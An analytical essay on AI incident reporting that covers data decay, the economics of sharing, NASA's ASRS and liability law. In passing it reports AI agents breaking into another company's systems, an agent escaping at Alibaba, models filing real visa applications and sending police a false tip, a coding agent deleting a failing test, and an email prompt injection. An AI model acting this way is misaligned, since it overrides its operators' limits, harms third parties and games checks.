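A fast review cannot make up for slow detection. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police. By the time anyone could start writing the report, a detail with a two-day half-life would have lost almost all its value, while the lesson from the incident would have lost about a tenth of its value.

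### What expires in an AI incident report

Some AI incidents involve an attacker, and their reports contain ordinary threat indicators, which lose value as they do in other security reports. In other incidents, an AI system fails on its own, and the details lose value when developers or customers change the system.

Like a file fingerprint, the exact text of a malicious prompt quickly loses its value for detection. An attacker can reword the prompt in seconds, so a filter that looks for the original text will soon miss new versions. But the prompt can remain useful as a test for years. An engineer can run it against a repaired system to see whether the repair worked, and against other systems to look for the same weakness.

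How long a model's version number stays useful depends on how the developer distributes the model. If customers use it over the internet, the developer can replace it for all of them in one day, and no one then needs a warning about the old version. If customers download the model, some may run the old version for years, and the developer cannot recall it. Details about settings and permissions can stay useful even after the model is replaced, because a company may keep the same ones through several changes of model.

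Failure patterns probably keep their value longest. Anthropic's model filed its mistaken visa applications in both May and August 2026, so the problem lasted for months inside the company best placed to notice it. The pattern also doesn't depend on a particular model version, so any agent with internet access might make the same mistake.

Patches make it harder to judge how long a weakness will last. When a criminal's server shuts down, anyone can see that it no longer responds. When a developer announces that it has fixed an AI system, outsiders may not know whether it corrected the underlying failure or only blocked the reported example. Public advisories about the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's office assistant left this unclear. If the model itself failed to distinguish commands hidden in an email from the user's, a new email filter would protect that assistant but not another product built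 on the same model. If the model was sound and only the filter was missing, the lesson would apply mainly to products without one. Readers could not tell which was true, so they did not know how widely the weakness applied or how long it would last.

Readers could check whether a weakness still exists if the report included a test for it. In MISP, a new sighting restores an indicator's score. The equivalent for an AI weakness would be to repeat the test on each new version of the system and report whether the system still fails. Readers can't do this if a sanitized report leaves out the prompt and settings and provides no safe substitute, so they have to guess when the weakness is no longer a concern.

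### Whether the removed details would have expired anyway

Some of the details that reviewers remove from incident reports would soon have become useless anyway. An attacker's address may be worth blocking for only a few days, and a stolen password is worth watching for only until its owner changes it. If a review takes a month, removing such details does little harm beyond that of the delay, except to readers who want to search old logs.

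The details that lawyers remove lose their value much more slowly. The cause of an incident, the safeguard that failed and the time it took to notice the problem could have remained useful for years, longer than most other details in the report.

The argument also fails for versions and settings, as the invented booking agent shows. The full report named version 4.2.0.1 with shared memory on and was worth $8,000 per reader. The vaguer one named only appointment-booking agents and was worth $4,000. Suppose half the companies with the affected configuration upgrade to a safe version before the report comes out.

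The full report now applies to 4% of readers instead of 8%. Of the readers it applies to, 60% still have the flaw, so all of them should pay $20,000 for a check that avoids an expected loss of $120,000, a net gain of $100,000 each. The report is therefore worth 0.04 × $100,000, or $4,000 per reader, half its original value.

The vaguer report still applies to 25% of readers, because companies that upgrade still run booking agents. But the share of those readers with the flaw has fallen from 18% to about 9%. A check is worth its price only if that share is at least 10%, so the report no longer gives readers a reason to buy one and has no value. Removing the version made the report lose its value sooner, because readers could no longer tell whether an upgrade had already protected them.

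The reasons for hiding a detail can expire too. A customer's name may remain sensitive for life, while a trade secret remains sensitive until competitors discover it. A working malicious prompt is most dangerous before the developer fixes the system. Afterward, it may be safe to publish, and engineers can still use it as a test. Publishing it is safe only if the fix works and other companies' systems do not have the same weakness, and it is difficult to check those other systems without showing the companies the prompt.

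## Why organizations report and why they hold back

A company that can describe its incident safely and in time still has to decide whether to share it. In the invented booking case, the full report was worth $8,000 to each reader. If 100 companies read it, they gain $800,000 in total, but the vendor that wrote it gains nothing because it already knows about its own flaw. Suppose the vendor expects to spend $10,000 on engineers and lawyers and to lose $40,000 of business if customers recognize it. A vendor that considered only its own finances would not share the report, although sharing would save others 16 times what it cost the vendor. The vaguer version might reduce the lost business to $10,000, but the vendor would still lose money by sharing it.

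### When free-riding wins

Free-riding means using what others share without contributing. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modeled it with two companies. Each decides how much to spend on security, trying to minimize the sum of that spending and its expected losses from attacks. Each can also share part of what its spending produces, which protects the other company as if that company had spent more itself.

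Suppose two companies would each spend $100,000 on security without sharing information. In the simplest version of the model, if an outside body forced them to share half of what they learned, each would spend about $67,000. Each would also benefit from half of the other's spending, so both would be as safe as before. In other versions, security can rise or fall, but each company's total cost always goes down.

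If company A keeps everything to itself while company B still shares half, B gets no help and spends the full $100,000. A benefits from half of that spending and spends only $50,000 itself, which is $17,000 less than if it had shared. The model doesn't count the cost of writing reports or any embarrassment, so A loses by sharing only because B then relies on A's work, spends less and has less to share back.

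Gordon and colleagues conclude that companies will share nothing if the choice is left to them. In their example, a company whose partner withholds everything pays $100,000 whether it shares or not, so even a small cost of writing reports would be enough to stop it from sharing. They deliberately left out rivalry, which would give a company another reason not to share if it profits from a competitor's breach. They also cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident. Fewer than 10% said it notified an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, an industry group set up to share this kind of information.

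Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, added competition for customers. In their model, a company that shares security information could suffer a leak, which would drive some customers away. One such leak happened in 2003, when a hacker intercepted documents from CERT, a government-sponsored center for reporting security flaws, and posted details of a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software.

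Sharing can also raise a company's profits indirectly. If company A shares what it knows with its competitor B, customers trust B's product more and B can charge more for it. A can then raise its own price without losing as many customers to B. Gal-Or and Ghose find that companies share some information if sharing makes customers more confident, and none if it makes them less confident. They also find that companies never share everything, but this result depends heavily on an assumption that leaks become very costly when companies share everything.

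The table combines the two models, using invented figures for the effect on sales. In the last row, A earns $40,000 from higher prices and loses $15,000 to leaks.

| What company A does | A's cost if B shares half | A's cost if B shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Shares nothing | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Shares half, with no effect on sales | $67,000 | $100,000 |
| Shares half, with a net gain of $25,000 from sales | $42,000 | $75,000 |

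Free-riding is the better choice in the first comparison, but sharing becomes better once the gain from sales exceeds about $17,000. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, that gain is larger for big companies and for those whose products are easy to substitute for one another. Leading AI developers fit both descriptions. But the result depends on customers being reassured to learn that developers exchange incident reports, and reports of agents breaking into other companies' systems could easily alarm them instead.

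### Reciprocity, trust and the size of the group

Both models describe a single round of sharing, but companies in an industry deal with one another for years. A saves $17,000 in the first year by withholding. If B then stops sharing permanently, A spends $33,000 more in each later year than it would have if both had kept sharing. Selfish companies may therefore keep sharing as long as they expect the relationship to last and can see who contributes. Anonymous reporting removes the second condition, because B cannot tell whether any of the reports came from A. A trusted intermediary could restore it by counting each member's contributions without revealing who submitted which reports.

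Many sharing groups have not solved this problem. *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (2013), a study of the financial industry's sharing group, argues that common membership rules lead either to free-riding or to no sharing at all, and proposes adding an insurance option to membership. AIS, which lost about two-thirds of its participants after 2020, also let organizations receive indicators without contributing any. The US agency that investigates transport accidents gives outside parties who join its investigations access to information about the incident, which, according to Wei and Heim, makes them more willing to take part.

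In late 2023, Chi surveyed 90 people who exchange threat information for a living (*Sharing, Compared*, 2024). They strongly preferred to share it privately, through one-to-one messages and small groups of trusted peers. Participation in social media and public forums had fallen to 69%, from 84% in a survey two years earlier. Respondents also named legal liability as an obstacle to sharing. The sample was small, and Chi describes the results as directional, not statistically significant.

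A partial public report can lead to a fuller private exchange. One respondent was the first to publish details about a type of ransomware, but held some back. Other researchers then got in touch to share their findings and ask for the missing details. The public report was useful partly because readers knew whom to ask, which they could not have learned from an anonymous one.

Trust is easier to build in a small group, but anonymity is harder to keep, and people outside the group who need the information don't get it. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, say that many outside researchers who find a flaw in an AI system either report it to nobody or tell only one developer, even when other companies' systems have the same flaw. They attribute this to a lack of legal protection and the absence of a shared channel for passing findings on.

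### How a pilot reports to NASA

Aviation has the best-known answer to these problems. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and barely missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

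The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program in 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, a news item from a pilots' association, the FAA recognized that people would not trust a program run by the agency that could punish them. So it asked NASA, which does not regulate airlines or pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), opened in April 1976.

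The pilot Gabriel Accascina describes a typical case in the CircleID essay *Safe for Whom?*. A controller told Accascina to stay out of a busy block of airspace in California. Another radio call drowned out the words that distinguished "remain clear" from "you are cleared", so Accascina flew into a corner of the airspace. Nothing happened, and the pilot filed a report.

Reporters fill in a form with their name and contact details on a strip at the top. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and send out an alert if it describes a hazard that someone should fix. They group reports about the same event and choose which ones to analyze in full. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up anything confusing. NASA then removes the identifying details, returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing, and destroys the original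 report. The finished record goes into a public database.

The order of these steps preserves a lot of useful information. ASRS keeps reports confidential at first and anonymizes them only after analysts have used the identifying details to match a pilot's account with a controller's account of the same flight and to call reporters with questions. Once a report is anonymized, nobody can go back to the reporter or the original report with a question the analyst did not think of.

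The protection from penalties is narrower than the word "immunity" suggests. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency will not use an ASRS report against the people involved, but it can still act on a violation that it learns about some other way, for instance from radar. It may even make a formal finding against the pilot. It will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold:

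- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they filed with NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

NASA passes ASRS reports of accidents and crimes to other agencies with the names attached. It keeps all other reports confidential, and the FAA wrote in 2021 that there had been no breach under NASA's management. NASA also bars ASRS analysts, many of whom are active or retired pilots, from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

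ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million in total and was generally getting more than 10,000 a month. In February 2026, a slower month, 4,695 of the 8,846 reports came from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,418 from private and other general aviation pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants, and only 266 from controllers.

### What the narratives have taught

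Some reports lead directly to fixes. Pilots complained that new LED lights set into a runway were spoiling their night vision just before touchdown. The airport tried several settings, consulted pilots and adopted a dimmer one. In 2023 an alert led the FAA to discover that its charts for pilots and for controllers showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a beacon in the Chicago region.

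A single report can also reveal a pattern. One pilot felt the wings oscillate after light turbulence in an aircraft with winglets, upturned wingtips that the owner had bought separately. In a reply quoted by NASA (2021), the FAA said it looked further and found some 40 similar incidents. This required knowing about the winglets, but not the name of the pilot or airline. The FAA notes that ASRS records omitted the aircraft's make and model until 1995, so a search of older records is likely to miss a fault in a particular type of aircraft.

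Over time, the narratives have also influenced how crews work. NASA says they contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which forbids nonessential conversation during critical parts of a flight, and helped shape the training that teaches crews to question one another. It also credits ASRS with changing the title "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring", which describes what the second pilot should do. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents these changes prevented.

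Accascina's case suggests why so much useful information survives de-identification in aviation. A report could say only that another radio call blocked part of an instruction and that the pilot heard permission instead of a refusal. This would identify nobody among thousands of pilots but would still contain the whole lesson, because readers everywhere use similar radios and the same phrases. Readers of an AI incident report often run different systems, so they need to know how the system involved was configured before they can tell whether the lesson applies to them.

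Narratives also preserve the order of causes, which category labels omit. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) points out that sorting such reports by topic does not recover how the events were connected. "Communication problem" would be a correct label for Accascina's report, but it would not help anyone avoid a similar incident.

### What the database cannot show

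ASRS reports can't be used to measure how often something happens. A hundred reports of a problem could mean 200 events of which pilots reported half, or 1,000 of which they reported a tenth. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* relayed NASA's view that the increase in reports in 2023 showed engagement rather than danger. That may well be right, but the counts could not have disproved it. ASRS also received slightly fewer reports in 2023 (106,087) than in 2019 (107,879), before the pandemic grounded many flights.

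The public records are also a selection. According to FAA's *Business Rules* for the data, fewer than 20% of submitted reports enter the database, and analysts choose them for how interesting they are. ACSF (2026), a business aviation safety group, similarly considers data from its own reporting program good for directing attention to risks but not for measuring how much those risks have changed.

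NASA once tried to measure event rates by surveying pilots. The National Academies reviewed the results and found that many answers contained implausibly large numbers of events and flights. They suggested asking pilots to check their logbooks before answering.

No one verifies most of the accounts, either. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that it cannot confirm the details. According to the FAA, even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight data recorder's readings. An unverified report can still justify a closer look, as with the winglets, if someone has the authority and records to take one.

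### Whether anonymity brings more reports or franker ones

ASRS offers both confidentiality and protection from penalties, so its growth doesn't show which one persuades people to file. Its director, Linda Connell, told General Aviation News (2012) that "the immunity is an incentive for people to put pen to paper." The FAA agrees that some people file to limit their own liability, though it thinks this is becoming less common. If some pilots file for this reason, the database probably overrepresents violations they expect the FAA to discover, relative to those nobody else would notice.

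Air traffic controllers provide a rough test of whether confidentiality alone is enough to get people to report. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, controllers sent 8,077 reports directly to ASRS over ten years, and never more than 1,689 in a year. After they got their own program, with separate terms on penalties, they filed 8,474 reports through it in 2010 alone. ASRS had already offered them confidentiality, so something else must explain most of the increase, perhaps the new terms, better promotion or a more convenient form.

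The evidence on candor is weaker. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* argues that accident investigators often struggle to get the facts because admitting an error can ruin a survivor, and that confidential reports of lesser incidents avoid this problem. ACSF also asserts that crews describe their own errors more fully when reporting does not lead to enforcement. Both claims are plausible, but they come from organizations that run such programs, and neither rests on a comparison of protected and unprotected accounts of the same events.

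The rules do at least remove one reason for pilots to distort their reports. Unless a report concerns an accident or a crime, the FAA can read the narrative only after NASA has removed the identifying details. The pilot's protection depends on proof of filing, so a flattering account gives no more protection than an honest one. But adding detail doesn't increase protection either, so any extra detail has to come from the reporter's goodwill or the analyst's phone call. Analysts could not make that call if reports were anonymous from the start, so such a system might attract more reports but yield less information from each.

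Researchers could test whether a promise of protection makes pilots more candid by comparing their accounts, with and without that promise, to flight recorder data. They could do the same for AI incidents by comparing a company's reports to the agent's logs, if the company let them see both.

### From pilots to AI developers

Wei and Heim call ASRS the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that does not regulate, and several proposals for AI refer to it. The comparison is weakest on who files. A pilot decides alone whether to report, usually about a personal mistake, and can also report an airline's or airport's failing without asking permission. An AI company's report goes through managers and lawyers who are responsible for the whole business. Allowing individual engineers to report would avoid that, but they have no government license, so a regulator could not encourage them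 to report by promising not to suspend it. They may also fear their employer more than the government, and their employer owns the logs that would support their account.

A rival AI developer could use an incident report to win customers or copy a design, whereas a pilot at another airline gains nothing from knowing who misheard an instruction. There are perhaps eight leading AI developers, so rivals could also often guess which one a report came from. NASA can recruit analysts from the many retired pilots and air traffic controllers. An equivalent body for AI would need people who understand the newest systems, and many of those people work for or own shares in the companies that would be reporting.

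Pilots also know that somebody may be watching. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's essay in August 2026, observed that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot files a report, while an AI oversight body would have to rely on what companies volunteered. Protection from penalties gives a company little reason to report an incident if it doesn't expect to be penalized for staying silent.

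Suppose controllers would notice half of all flights into closed airspace, and a suspension would cost the pilot $10,000. Filing a report is then worth up to $5,000 to the pilot and takes perhaps an hour. Now suppose an AI company has an internal incident that would bring a $1 million fine, but the regulator has a 2% chance of finding out. A promise to waive the fine is worth $20,000 to the company. If reporting adds a 5% chance of losing $1 million in lawsuits or lost contracts, it costs the company an expected $50,000, so the company does better by staying silent.

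Some AI incidents do have outside witnesses. By Flores's account, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by OpenAI's agents five days before OpenAI disclosed it. Victims can detect an incident when an agent reaches their systems, but not when the failure stays inside the developer's own. Even the developer may not recognize what happened. Flores also describes an agent's escape at the Chinese company Alibaba, where a firewall raised the alarm and the team at first suspected an ordinary security problem. They identified their own agent as the source only after matching the firewall's timestamps with its training records.

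Aviation relies on flight recorders as well as radar, and many airlines run software that checks the recorder data for unusual events. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* notes that many of these programs give crews an incentive to write an account when the software flags their flight. The crew's account explains why the event happened. Agent logs could prompt reports in the same way, but if only the company saw the alerts, it could still decide not to share them.

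### Sharing without immunity

Some in the industry think AI companies will share incident reports without special protection. More than 120 organizations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, support SAFE, a proposed exchange for AI agent incidents that has no formal safe harbor. In Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, Nvidia's Julien Soriano says there has been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. The backers are counting on security teams' long-standing habit of exchanging information about threats.

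Respondents to Chi's survey said that tips from other companies had prevented breaches. One learned from a contact that attackers had compromised a supplier connected to the respondent's own network. Companies evidently keep sharing such tips despite worries about liability, because the people involved know one another and expect the favor to be returned.

But security teams mostly share what attackers did. A bank that shares a hostile address reveals only that somebody attacked it, while an AI developer that reports a break-in by its own agent reveals that it lost control of its product. Companies hold back a lot even when sharing threat information, as the tracking experiment with 30 security vendors showed. Soriano was also speaking before the exchange had begun, when supporting it required little. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, pointed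 out notable absences from the alliance behind the exchange.

The backers' comparison with aviation also combines two separate systems. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE follows the ASRS model and likened the software that records an agent's actions to a flight recorder. But ASRS does not investigate most of its reports, and it sends accident reports elsewhere with names attached. SAFE would ask for reports of near misses, which ASRS handles, but also of cases in which an agent broke into another company's system or exposed confidential data. These cases are closer to the accidents and crimes that ASRS excludes. A company would therefore disclose the events most likely to bring penalties, without the protection that pilots get for much smaller mistakes.

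## What legal protection covers and whether it buys detail

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery, so a company that writes down how its AI system hurt someone may later have to give that account to the injured person's lawyers. McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that this prospect keeps companies from recording AI incidents. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and expected companies and governments to build and share their own collections, but eight years later that has mostly not happened.

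The argument rests on tort law, which lets people sue over harm. A plaintiff must show that a harm occurred, and an incident report records one. Courts are also applying product liability, a branch of tort law, to more software. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome. McGregor thinks courts may treat AI systems the same way. That possibility gives the companies that best understand their failures the most reason not to describe them. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

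McGregor doesn't count the reports that lawyers prevented, and such a count would be hard to get, but a hypothetical case shows the incentive not to write them. Suppose a written analysis of a serious failure would save a company $200,000 by preventing a repeat. There is a 5% chance that a victim sues, and the analysis would then add $6 million to the damages. Writing it has an expected cost of $300,000, so the company does better to write nothing, even for its own engineers. A law that kept the analysis out of court would remove that cost, but a law against suing companies for sharing it would not, because the victim would sue over the injury.

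McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the incidents into engineering requirements. In the visa case, the requirement might be that test environments must block live websites. By sharing it, the company could warn other developers without admitting anything.

Involving lawyers does not guarantee secrecy. American law protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but in 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a report its lawyers had commissioned on its data breach. Trying to keep this protection can also make reports less detailed. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), based on interviews with people who handle breaches, found that lawyers often told investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, or to write no report at all.

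### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress tried to make sharing legally safer with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law behind AIS. The act covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. According to DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), an indicator is information necessary to describe or identify things such as a method of defeating a security control, a vulnerability, or the harm an incident caused. The definition therefore covers more than malicious addresses. A software publisher can share a flaw in its own product, and an engineering company can describe the types of files a thief took.

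Under the guidance, context can also qualify, such as how a system normally ran before an attacker compromised it. Even a victim's identity may sometimes count. So the Act did not forbid sharing most of the context that AIS participants missed. But the guidance also says that AIS uses standardized fields to limit what people can submit, which reduces the risk of sharing irrelevant personal information. The narrow format was therefore partly a privacy measure, and it excluded details before any reviewer saw them.

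The Act requires very little redaction, and anything beyond that is the company's choice. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a company must remove any information that it knows at the time of sharing to be personal information about a specific individual, unless that information is directly related to the threat. It can do this by hand or with software. In the invented hospital case, the hospital would have to remove J. Patel's name but could keep the fake invoice, the twice-daily contact with the server and its own name.

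What the company gets in return depends on who receives the information.

| Protection | Sent through DHS's channels | Sent to another agency, such as the FBI | Sent to another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing | yes | usually no | yes |
| Exemption from public-records laws | yes | yes | not needed |
| Sharing does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection | yes | yes | not listed |
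| Limits on use by regulators | yes | yes | not needed |
| Exemption from antitrust law | not needed | not needed | yes |

The "usually" allows for two exceptions, because a company is also protected from lawsuits when it tells its own federal regulator about a threat or answers an agency's questions about an indicator it has already shared. The gap in the last column matters more to how much detail companies share. If a lawyer's analysis explains why a safeguard failed, sending it to a rival could forfeit the privilege that keeps it out of court. *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, an article from the law firm Wiley, argues that strengthening privilege and protection from lawsuits would improve sharing.

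The protection from lawsuits is narrow. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) bars suits over sharing or receiving indicators, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, likewise describes it as covering lawsuits arising "from the act of sharing itself." In the booking case, Hillview could not sue the vendor for warning others about a vulnerability, but it could still sue over its 16 cancelled bookings. The exemption from public-records laws stops a journalist from getting the government's copy of a report, but a plaintiff can ask the company for its own. The Act therefore does little about the fear McGregor describes.

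Agencies may not use the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities, although it can inform new cybersecurity rules. But U.S. Code provisions on information shared with the government let agencies use it to investigate certain crimes, including computer fraud. A bank that reports an attack would presumably welcome an investigation of the attacker, but a developer might not welcome one if its own agent broke into another company's computers.

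### AI failures that are not cyber threats

The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. The definition leaves out authorized activity that happens to have bad effects. Many AI incidents fall into this category because the agent had permission to act but used it badly.

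The table applies the Act's definitions to some of the incidents discussed above and to one familiar kind of chatbot failure. No court has ruled on any of them, so the answers are interpretations.

| Incident | Covered by the Act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face | yes | The agents entered another company's systems without permission |
| A malicious email makes Microsoft's assistant reveal data | yes | The report would describe a vulnerability and a way to exploit it |
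| The booking agent cancels another clinic's appointments | perhaps | Nobody attacked, but shared memory may have defeated the separation between customers |
| A model files visa applications on the real website | probably not | The site accepted the forms as it would from anyone |
| A model sends the police a false tip | probably not | The tip was false, but the model did not defeat a security control |
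| A coding agent deletes a failing test | probably not | The agent presumably had permission to edit the files |
| A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice | no | The advice harms a person, not a computer system |

The booking case might qualify because the Act defines a vulnerability as any attribute of software or procedure that could help defeat a security control. The definition requires neither an attacker nor harm. A vendor's lawyer could therefore make the report eligible by describing the failure as a flaw in the barrier between customers. Saying that the agent misunderstood a request would probably not work, even if that were more accurate.

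*The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that the Act's existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He would still like Congress to add definitions for things like distillation attacks, in which somebody trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model. The Act excludes actions that only break a consumer agreement, so some distillation may currently fall outside it.

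Experts also raised the problem with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists insufficient data sharing among the main challenges for people who defend networks with AI. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that the experts cited uncertainty over liability as a major reason companies hesitated to share information about AI tools.

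McGregor recommends that governments begin with AI security incidents, since they have decades of experience with software vulnerabilities and would face less political opposition. That is probably right politically, but it would mean starting with the top rows of the table, where companies already have some protection, and leaving the failures in the bottom rows until later.

### What happened when the protection lapsed

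Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years, and its lapses created an unplanned chance to compare sharing with and without the protections. The protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, another Wiley article, says the February renewal applied retroactively from the first expiration. That renewal ran to September 30, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that another temporary measure would extend it to December 11, 2026.

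By late November, Congress had not agreed on a longer renewal. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, describes a letter in which 35 business groups asked for ten more years. The House's version of the annual defense bill includes that extension, but the Senate's does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, will accept a long renewal only if it also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

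Before CISA 2015 first lapsed, a Democratic Senate staffer suggested in CyberScoop's *Here's what could happen if CISA 2015 expires next month* that the flow of threat information might fall by 80% to 90%. Amy Shuart of Business Roundtable, a group of large companies, expected the vast majority of private sharing to stop because general counsels would take over decisions from security chiefs. CyberScoop noted that others thought these warnings were exaggerated and that some of the organizations issuing them benefited from the law.

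The effects reported afterward were much milder. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) says that sharing slowed but did not collapse. In Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January*, Errol Weiss, the security chief of Health-ISAC, which exchanges threat information among health organizations, says he saw almost no effect on sharing among members. He says the "real hit" was to organizations' willingness to share with the federal government. Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that there had not been "too much change", although the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers.

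The prediction about lawyers was more accurate. Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Exposes Companies to Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* describes legal teams working out what their companies had been sharing and with whom, and rewriting the disclosure rules. A member of a software industry group also said, either to CNAS's researchers or publicly, that lawyers were now more involved before companies shared anything.

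These accounts are impressions, and none includes a count. The lapses were also a weak test, because they were short and most companies expected Congress to renew the law. MeriTalk's *Shutdown Leaves Cyber Info Sharing in Legal Limbo, Experts Warn* quotes one security company, Halcyon, saying it planned to carry on as though the protections still applied. FDD (2026), another think tank, found that some companies promised to keep sharing while others would not say whether they would. A permanent expiration might do more damage. Weiss and Daniel mention other causes for the decline in what the government itself shares, including staff and budget cuts.

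After companies in Health-ISAC lost their protection against lawsuits and antitrust claims, they kept exchanging information with people they trusted but became more cautious with the government, which can regulate them and must answer public-records requests. Legal protection seems to matter most where trust is weakest. Nobody reported whether the information that companies did share became less detailed.

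### The privilege for patient safety

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 comes closer to solving McGregor's problem. It lets hospitals and other healthcare providers send accounts of errors to patient safety organizations, expert bodies that the federal health department certifies. The analysis a hospital prepares for such a body is privileged, so with narrow exceptions a plaintiff cannot obtain it or use it in court.

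If a nurse injects the wrong drug, the patient's chart records which drug and when, and the patient's lawyer can get the chart. The hospital's analysis might add that two vials looked alike, that the ward was understaffed and that another nurse had nearly made the same mistake a week earlier. If the hospital wrote that analysis for its patient safety organization, the lawyer cannot get it but can still question the nurses under oath about the same events.

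A patient safety organization can compare full accounts from many hospitals and send advice back to them. It can also pass records without identifying details to a national network of databases, which opened in 2019, 14 years after the law passed. The network mainly publishes statistics from standardized forms. The public can learn which kinds of error hospitals report, but the explanation about the vials mostly stays between the hospital and its safety organization.

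The evidence on learning comes largely from hospitals' own reports. The health department's inspector general found in *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare worked with one of these organizations, and 80% of those hospitals said its feedback had helped prevent future events. This is encouraging, but the hospitals had chosen to take part and were likely to think well of the arrangement. The survey also did not measure harm to patients or compare privileged accounts with unprivileged ones.

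Courts have disagreed about how far the privilege extends. In 2012, an Illinois appeals court refused to let a state regulator obtain medication error reports from the pharmacy chain Walgreens. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court ruled against a hospital that had put its incident reports into its patient-safety system and withheld them from a family. State law required the hospital to keep those reports, and Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of adverse incidents. Kentucky's Supreme Court took a middle position in 2016, ruling that a hospital can protect its analysis if it meets its state reporting duties separately.

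A company that must report an AI incident to the state could face the same difficulty, because a single document written for both purposes may lose its privilege. Writing a short mandatory report and a separate, fuller analysis would be safer. That would protect the detail but also keep it from the regulator.

### What the AI laws protect

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must publish an anonymized, aggregated annual summary that leaves out trade secrets.

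This confidentiality protects very little detail because the law requires so little. A report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. It does not have to include the version, the logs, the permissions or the cause. The law also does not keep the developer's own records out of court.

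The threshold for reporting also limits what the public summaries can convey. Most of the qualifying events involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases such a risk. If two developers report one event each in a year, the office will have almost nothing to aggregate. It could publish a count of two, from which engineers would learn nothing, or describe the events and let readers guess which of about eight developers reported them.

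New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline makes it more likely that a warning arrives while traces of the incident are still useful. But a report filed within three days will probably describe symptoms with little explanation, unless the state follows up.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act generally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents within 15 days, and lets them file an incomplete report first and finish it later. They must then investigate, but they may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until they have informed the authorities. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so it is too soon to know how much detail these reports will contain.

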